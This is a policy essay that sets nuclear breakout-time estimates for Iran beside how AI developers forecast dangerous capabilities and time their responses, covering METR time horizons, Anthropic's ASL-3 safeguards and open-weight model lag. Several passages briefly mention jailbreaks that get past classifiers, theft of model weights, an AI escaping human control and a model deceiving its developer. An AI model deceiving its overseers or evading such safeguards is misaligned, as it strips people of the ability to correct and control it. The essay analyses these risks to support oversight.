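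### How the standard lost its force

In Greenberg's account, the governments that had to apply the law steadily dismantled it over the two decades after 1978. The Carter administration reviewed each request separately. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would give some countries long-term approval in advance. Agreements with Sweden and Norway in 1984 each gave 30 years' consent to send spent fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing. Returning the plutonium would still have needed separate approval.

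The agreement with Japan, which went to Congress in 1987, dropped that restriction. It let Japan reprocess American fuel in Japan for the life of the agreement, including in plants not yet built. Greenberg uses the phrase "trust us" to summarise the mixture of technical, industrial and political considerations on which the administration based its finding of timely warning.

GAO advised Congress that the agreement did not meet the standard. GAO's *B-230201* (1988) said that nobody could be confident of timely warning throughout 30 years, because conversion times, safeguards and political relations might all change. The Senate nevertheless rejected a resolution against the agreement by 53 to 30. By 1996 another agreement, with the European atomic energy community EURATOM, allowed reprocessing at any facility EURATOM chose and gave the United States no right of consent.

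Greenberg argues for a return to the stricter reading but concedes that a court would probably uphold the looser one. The objection to 30-year approvals does not depend on the legal question, because warning time is a comparison between two estimates, and either can go out of date. Officials repeat that comparison when they approve each request separately, but make it only once if they approve everything in advance.

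### The slow response to Natanz

The case of Iran shows most clearly how long governments take to react. In August 2002 the world learned that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz, which was then little more than a hole in the ground. Ford (2014) traces the response in *Iranian Nuclear Negotiating and the World's Nonproliferation “OODA Loop”*. Britain, France and Germany made a separate deal with Iran, which held up action at the Security Council. The IAEA did not find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations until September 2005, and the case reached the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after the discovery. The first UN sanctions came that December. By then Iran had covered the site with earth and concrete, and centrifuges there had been enriching uranium for eight months.

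Ford, an American nonproliferation official, explains this with an idea from the US Air Force strategist John Boyd. In a conflict, each side repeatedly observes the situation, orients itself, decides and acts, a cycle that Boyd called the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before the other has responded to the last change. Ford argues that Iran did this for years, taking steps that were hard to undo while other governments were still debating the previous ones.

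Delay also meant that more pressure was needed to persuade Iran to give up its programme. By the time governments agreed on a given level of pressure, Iran had invested so much more in enrichment that this level was no longer enough. Ford thinks that the sanctions in force by 2014 might have persuaded Iran to abandon its programme had they been imposed in 2003, but admits that nobody can know. According to US intelligence, Iran did suspend some of its weapons work around 2003, when it feared severe consequences and American troops had just overrun Iraq.

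In a speech he gave while on the White House staff, Ford (2017) concluded that detecting violations was hard but that enforcing the rules was apparently harder. He said that US officials had believed since 1991 that Iran wanted nuclear weapons, and that North Korea had built its arsenal faster than others could apply pressure. Sanctions have had some success. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with an instrumental role in moving North Korea towards the 1994 agreement on its nuclear programme, although that agreement later collapsed. Lawfare credits sanctions by a coalition of the United States, China, Russia and the main European powers with forcing Iran to negotiate in 2012, ten years after the discovery of Natanz.

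### Slowing the violator down: the 2015 agreement

The 2015 agreement with Iran sought to give governments more time to respond, instead of relying on them to respond faster. The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of about a year, meaning that Iran would need that long to produce enough material for one bomb if it decided to abandon the limits. Before the agreement, the Obama administration had put the breakout time at two to three months. According to Brundage, a long breakout time is desirable because it leaves more time to negotiate a way out of a crisis.

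Breakout time ends when a state has enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, whereas conversion time runs until the state has turned the uranium into bomb components.

For uranium, breakout time depends mainly on how many centrifuges a state has, how efficient they are, and what material it can feed into them. The material matters because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Cochran calculates that making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year takes about 2,700 centrifuges of an early Pakistani design if the state starts from natural uranium, but fewer than 900 if it starts from uranium enriched to 4%. A state with a fixed number of centrifuges would therefore finish about three times as fast with the 4% material, provided it had the roughly 620 kg needed.

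In 2014, according to Ford, Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, about 10,000 of them running, and almost 8.5 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The agreement limited the following:

- **Stock:** Iran could keep only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. This is roughly a third of what Cochran's calculation requires for one bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium.
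- **Enrichment level:** Iran could not enrich above 3.67%. More than half of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done at that level, but the limit kept Iran from building up uranium at 20%, from which the rest goes much faster.
- **Centrifuges:** For ten years Iran could enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges, roughly half the number that had been running, and they had to be of its oldest type. The restriction on type was essential, because one modern centrifuge can replace several old ones.

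These limits worked together. A small stock would have added little time if Iran could still run tens of thousands of centrifuges, and 5,000 centrifuges could have quickly produced enough material for a bomb from several tonnes of enriched uranium. The agreement dealt with plutonium separately by requiring Iran to redesign its reactor at Arak, which as planned would have produced 9 or 10 kg of plutonium a year, more than a significant quantity.

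Ford accepted in 2017 that the agreement was keeping Iran at least 12 months from a bomb's worth of material, but objected that key limits would start to expire in 2026 and that the agreement had made Iran's enrichment legitimate. Before the agreement, Ford had predicted that if Iran cheated, governments would again argue over the evidence and give diplomacy one more chance. A year is much longer than the ten days that worried Cochran, but much shorter than the four years and four months between the discovery of Natanz and the first UN sanctions. Governments might well act faster against a country openly racing to build a bomb than against one excavating a site, but this was never tested under the agreement.

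### From a year to days, and then to no estimate

The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, installed more advanced centrifuges and from 2021 enriched uranium to 60%, a level that needs little further work to reach weapons grade. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior US defence official, told Congress that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. *Snapping Back and Looking Forward* (Ford, 2025) describes the agreement as "in tatters".

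The inspectors detected all of this. The IAEA could still estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing the country. Inspectors could not determine whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and Brundage notes that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. The United States joined the attack, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, except for one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but inspectors had never seen.

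The attack came before Iran was known to have a bomb, so there had been time for some response. But force can be used within days, while sanctions against Iran had taken years to agree on and longer to have an effect. The short breakout time did not make war inevitable, and Brundage thinks the 2015 agreement could plausibly have prevented the crisis if it had still been in place.

The response also led to inspectors losing access. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites since June 2025, and a second war, which began in February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state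 media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

The IAEA's latest figure is still 440.9 kg. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location. Without those facts and a count of working centrifuges, it can no longer supply the figures others need to calculate a breakout time.

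## Estimating how soon a dangerous capability could arrive

Analysts estimating Iran's breakout time know which figures they are missing, but with AI it is less clear what to measure. The equivalent of conversion time would be how long a developer would need to get from today's best model to a capability that could enable severe harm. Estimating it would require knowing how far today's model is from that capability and how fast models are improving. Researchers can say a fair amount about the rate of improvement but very little about the distance.

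### Why AI has no conversion time

Cochran and the IAEA disagree about whether a significant quantity of plutonium is about 1 kg or 8 kg, but inspectors can weigh either amount. AI companies, by contrast, mostly describe dangerous capabilities in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help, which has no agreed unit. A model that scores 60% on a cybersecurity test is probably a better hacker than one that scores 40%, but the scores don't measure how close either is to causing a disaster.

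There is no stock of material to count either, and what a model can do depends partly on who is using it and with what tools. The amount of plutonium that can be extracted from a spent fuel assembly varies far less with the chemist's skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example involving GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one test, the model could exploit only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers connected it to better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

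AI may also speed up AI research, whereas plutonium does nothing to speed up its own conversion. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that AI systems will automate research, producing more and better AI systems that do still more research. If this loop kept accelerating, people would have very little time to notice problems and react. An estimate made just after one test could be badly out of date before the next.

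Evaluators may not be skilled enough to find a dangerous capability. A nuclear inspector can count fuel assemblies without knowing how to build a bomb, but an AI evaluator has to get the model to show the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators must be better at this than the attackers they are worried about. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. They also warn that evaluators may struggle to keep up if AI takes over AI research. Shah and colleagues likewise expect a system to become harder to supervise as its abilities further exceed the supervisor's.

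### Replies to these difficulties

The IAEA's conversion times are rough estimates too, and AI developers could accept similar roughness. Shah and colleagues describe a procedure that closely resembles the IAEA's. A developer defines the capability level at which misuse becomes possible, links it to a score on a set of tests, forecasts when its models will reach that score, and prepares safeguards by then. The weak point is the link between the score and real harm, which is much harder to check than the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

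Evaluators can also have advantages that attackers lack. A developer can give them a version of the model without safety training, or let them train it specifically for a dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work, but only while attackers cannot obtain the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model.

Another reply is that AI can help with inspections. Shah and colleagues intend to use AI to oversee more powerful AI and possibly to do some of the safety research. So far, though, AI has been of little use for designing tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

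The most important point for setting the testing interval is that AI seems to improve without large jumps. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not leap ahead as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. A developer that tests after each moderate increase in these inputs should then find its models only a little more capable than last time. It can also plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arrive over the next few increases in scale and leave more distant ones for later.

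This supports spacing tests by the amount of progress much more than spacing them by the calendar. Shah and colleagues assume no limit on how fast capabilities improve from month to month, because the inputs might start to grow much faster. Their assumption of smooth progress is also about general capabilities, so one dangerous skill could still appear abruptly. Barnett and Thiergart object that tests of current models cannot predict a breakthrough, and that even a new way of prompting or equipping a model can cause a sudden improvement.

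The record since 2024 shows why the rate of progress matters even without sudden jumps. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures of capability, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A testing interval based on the earlier trend would have allowed more progress between tests than planned.

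### Effective compute and the sixfold buffer

If capabilities grow gradually with the inputs to AI development, a developer could use those inputs to decide when to test. The easiest input to measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. But algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computation produces a better model each year. Effective compute is a measure that accounts for this improvement. If a new method needs half the computation to train an equally good model, a developer that adopts it and uses as much computation as before has doubled its effective compute.

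Anthropic (2023) used this measure in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. The policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that the tests had to give a warning early enough that a model with up to six times as much effective compute as the one tested would still fall short of the dangerous level.

How long such a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows tenfold in a year, a sixfold buffer would last a little over nine months. If developers achieved tenfold growth in six months instead, the buffer would last less than five months under the same policy.

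It is harder to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that in one area of risk it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. Until someone can make them, a developer will not know whether its models are still safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute, even though it can measure the increase.

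The measure also misses some gains in capability. Better tools made GPT-4 Turbo much more effective at exploiting software flaws but added nothing to the computation used in training. Barnett and Thiergart note that some safety policies count anything that makes a model more capable as an increase in effective compute. That definition includes such gains, but the developer then has to test the model to find out how much its effective compute has grown, so it can no longer use the measure to determine when a test is due.

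### Time horizons

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which is based on task performance rather than inputs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to estimate each task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task. The model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

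A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

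In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues found that the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

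At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best model's horizon would grow about 1.8-fold between tests three months apart (2^(3/3.6)) and about 3.2-fold between tests six months apart (2^(6/3.6)). If the horizon was 10 hours at one test, the trend would put it at about 18 hours three months later and 32 hours after six. At the old doubling time of seven months, 1.8-fold growth took six months, so a developer that tested every six months under the old trend would now have to test every three to see the same growth between tests.

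These figures measure task length and don't show how close a model is to any capability threshold. No one has shown that a model becomes dangerous at a particular horizon, such as 30 or 300 hours. A model whose horizon grows 3.2-fold could pass a threshold or remain far below it. METR's tasks also provide little direct evidence about biology. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ greatly, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

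Equal growth in the time horizon can reflect unequal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even when the doubling time is steady, models can be improving faster or slower than it suggests.

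The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, for instance because METR averages only successful attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of growth at the current rate. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong, but this has not been tested.

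Results for a single model can be much less certain still. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisits a January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. METR put the horizon of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, at about 12 hours. By March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at the faster rate METR found in November, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. METR had too few long tasks to give a more precise estimate, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had to build harder tasks before it could measure the newest models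 properly.

Some critics doubt that the horizons reflect real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most work depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. The criticism probably applies to a long plot to make a biological weapon, but less to breaking into a computer, where an attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

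### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Time horizons are measured mostly on public models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, evaluators used Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

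If AI progress speeds up, a company that keeps its testing schedule unchanged allows more progress between tests. At twice the earlier pace, six months contain as much progress as a year used to. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, they contain about eight months' worth, and at three times, eighteen months' worth.

The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

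The estimate also rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added recent unreleased internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks that, from the public models alone, one could still have argued that there was a single step up and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who watch only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

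METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about later progress, because better models supply more research labour but researchers also need computing power for their experiments. The doubling so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still slow progress later.

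Other researchers cannot check much of this. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations anyway. The reasoning behind the IAEA's figures is also confidential, but the figures are public and have hardly changed in decades, whereas AI forecasts are far less stable. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all came to expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

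### Simpler capabilities as early warnings

Evaluators can avoid some of this forecasting by testing for a simpler capability that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model that can carry out an entire cyberattack by itself can presumably also find a single flaw in a program. If a model cannot yet find such a flaw, the developer assumes that somewhat more powerful models will be safe too, and tests again before models become too powerful for that assumption to hold.

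Barnett and Thiergart call these precursor capabilities and describe two ways the method can fail. First, the gap between the simpler and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, so that a model acquires both between two tests. More frequent tests would help with that. Second, both capabilities may appear together, for example because one new training method produces them both, and then even frequent tests would give no warning.

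The IAEA's search for secret reprocessing plants relies on a similar idea. Its warning sign is more dependable than one for AI, because a state cannot get plutonium out of spent fuel without reprocessing it. Nobody has shown that an AI model must acquire its skills in a particular order.

Even with a suitable warning sign, people may disagree about whether a model has shown it. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant one, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of staff who used the model was weak evidence, partly because the sample was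 small and people are poor at judging such things.

The next dispute was over whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for accelerated research, which it had clarified in April to mean AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in a private version that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

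METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, and estimates that time horizons double in that time. An early warning is useful only if its recipients can agree on what it means before most of the time it was meant to provide has passed.

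### How soon open-weight models follow

A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but only on its own systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without these controls. If a company is the first to develop a dangerous capability, its safeguards can contain that capability only until open-weight models have it too. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how much time those safeguards provide.

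*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding, for each major open-weight release, when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. Leading releases were mostly about two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

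The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. The 64 days matter more for containment, because after that anyone could download a model with the same general score. If a test missed a dangerous capability in a closed model and the next test came six months later, open-weight models might have caught up by then.

A general score is only a rough guide to when a particular danger will spread. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), repeated the figure in late October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi might not have shortened the lag much, since *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports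 that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. That reduction may not last, because further training can enable a model to do things it previously failed at (Barnett and Thiergart), and anyone with the weights can attempt this.

Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model became public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that finds a dangerous capability months before release has those months to respond in addition to the published lag, as long as no one steals the weights. If it finds the capability only after release, part of the lag has already passed.

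## Estimating how long a response takes

The time a developer needs to respond to a dangerous capability depends on how much work remains when it is found. Someone has to confirm the result, decide what to do, build safeguards or switch on existing ones, and tell the government. People outside the company may then have to change their own systems. Some of these steps can overlap, so the response can take less time than all the steps added together. Developers have published useful dates for the safeguards but much less about the other steps.

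### Confirming the result and deciding

A test rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether it had reached the relevant threshold, the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than nine months later, despite running a randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

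Nine months is longer than the two-to-six-month lag Raschka found for most leading open-weight models. If a developer waited for certainty before doing anything else, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar general score before the wait ended.

Companies rarely publish how long their leaders take to decide once they have a result, but some evidence suggests they lose time at this stage. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

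### Building safeguards: Anthropic's ASL-3

The best-documented response by a developer is Anthropic's introduction of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which should make it hard to misuse a model through Anthropic's services, and a security standard, which should make it hard to steal the model's weights.

Anthropic published its plans on 15 October 2024. To prevent misuse, it wanted four layers of protection:

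- rules about which customers could use the model with fewer restrictions
- classifiers, which are AI models that check prompts and answers in real time and can block them
- slower and more thorough monitoring of conversations afterwards
- procedures for dealing quickly with new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions

The security plans included making access to the weights temporary and subject to approval, and using fake weights to expose intruders. By then, Anthropic's teams were already building the deployment safeguards, and many of the security measures were in place.

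In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its older protections because it judged the model to be far enough below the threshold. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected future models to soon approach or cross the threshold. It therefore decided to have ASL-3 protections ready for its next, most advanced model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. The company tested the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outside researchers for jailbreaks that got past them.

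The protections took effect when Claude Opus 4 launched on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). That was 219 days, or just over seven months, after Anthropic published its plans.

Seven months is a rough guide to how long such safeguards take to build. It leaves out the work done before October 2024, so the whole job took longer. Anthropic also made the job slightly easier eight days before activation, when it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. But a company that knew it had a dangerous model might have worked faster, and one copying a published method might need less time.

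### Why Anthropic did not wait for confirmation

Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required the stricter protections even without proof that a model was dangerous, if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on important tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, so it switched the protections on and kept testing.

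The company said it prepared early because it wanted to be able to apply the protections before it might need them, and because it expected the first version to have faults that it could find and fix only through use.

Acting before confirming the risk also had fairly small downsides in this case. The classifiers add a moderate amount of computation and sometimes block harmless questions, but Anthropic could remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. A company has more reason to wait for better evidence when a measure is hard to undo, such as deleting a model or publishing a security flaw.

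Doing two steps at once also saves time. Under the policy in force at the time, Anthropic would upgrade a model to ASL-3 while running a further test of its capabilities, to check that it did not need even stricter protections. Together, these would take only as long as the slower of the two.

### Repairs and restrictions take less time

Adjusting an existing safeguard takes much less time than building one. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against it "within days to weeks", depending on how serious the threat is. This is a target, not a record of how long past repairs took. One method is to generate many variations of the jailbreak with a language model and train a classifier to block them. Anthropic reports that this works well against similar jailbreaks but less well against different ones.

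Developers can also limit who gets a capability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to offer its strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted testers at first. A company can restrict access this way as soon as the model comes out, if it already knows whom to trust and can withhold the capability from everyone else.

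Neither measure does much about theft, since a thief with the weights can run the model without the classifiers or the restrictions on access.

Anthropic tries to gain time to respond to a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, which are very large. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than eleven days, giving the company a much better chance to notice the traffic and block it. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it hoped to make them tight enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed.

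### Security against states

ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups. Security against a determined state is far harder to achieve, and some threshold commitments depend on it.

Painter (2025), METR's policy director, says in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that many companies set these requirements by drawing on a report from the think tank RAND. The report sorts security into five levels. The third should deter non-state hackers, and the levels above it increasingly concern states. Painter mentions a debate about whether a company can keep a state out at all and, if so, for how long. RAND judged in 2024 that the highest level was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

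Painter doesn't estimate how long the work would take. Some companies have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that such a company might have to stop its research and assign its entire team to putting the required security in place.

Under the kind of commitment Painter describes, a developer that isn't ready stops advancing its models until the safeguards are in place, so the response time is also the length of the pause. A company that can build the safeguards in seven months knows roughly how long a pause it has promised, but one that needs security against states could be promising a pause of unknown length. Painter thought it quite likely that developers in this position would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a competitor was doing so.

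When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that some countermeasures it had envisioned for later thresholds, such as strong protection against misuse by states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. The company had hoped that governments would help by the time its models became that capable. Part of the response time for these safeguards therefore depends on how soon governments act.

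### Reporting deadlines for governments

Lawmakers have set deadlines for telling the authorities, which is one step of the response. The deadlines below are from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, and from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Time allowed for the first report |
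|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

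A reporting deadline limits how long a company may wait to report an incident. It does not oblige the government to act by a particular date, so it does not show how long a response takes. If a company reports after 72 hours, officials still have to assess the information, choose a response and carry it out. In the nuclear cases, governments took years to agree on sanctions even after inspectors had reported what they found.

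The reporting period also starts late for this purpose, because the rules mainly cover incidents. California's list includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It does not include a test that finds a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it. A company may therefore not have to report the most useful kind of warning as an incident, although other provisions require large developers to publish information about their assessments of catastrophic risk.

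Research on government readiness has focused more on what officials can do than on how fast they can do it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper helps to show which plans are missing and recommends ways to fill the gaps, but it does not provide a reaction time to compare with a testing interval.

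### Adaptation buffers

Some responses are outside the control of both developers and governments. If AI makes it easier to break into hospital computers, hospitals have to secure them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer". It begins when the first developer reaches a capability and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

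Toner introduced the term in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Once one developer has reached a capability, it becomes steadily cheaper for others to reach it, so preventing its spread indefinitely would require controlling more and more people and computers. Toner thinks it is more realistic and less authoritarian to accept that the capability will spread and to prepare before it does. For biological weapons, preparation might include screening orders for synthetic DNA and getting better at detecting outbreaks.

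The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long a buffer lasts. Epoch AI estimates this lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, which would give a hospital about half a year to respond. In practice the hospital would have less time, because part of the buffer passes before anyone finds the capability and tells the hospital. If the developer takes three months to discover the capability and another month to warn the hospital, a six-month buffer leaves two months to respond.

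*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes responses that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. In the case of cyberattacks on hospitals, the police could try to deter the attackers, software companies could repair the flaws, and hospitals could keep backups that let them continue treating patients. These measures take very different amounts of time. A hospital can test its backups within a week but may need years to replace an old scanner whose software is no longer updated.

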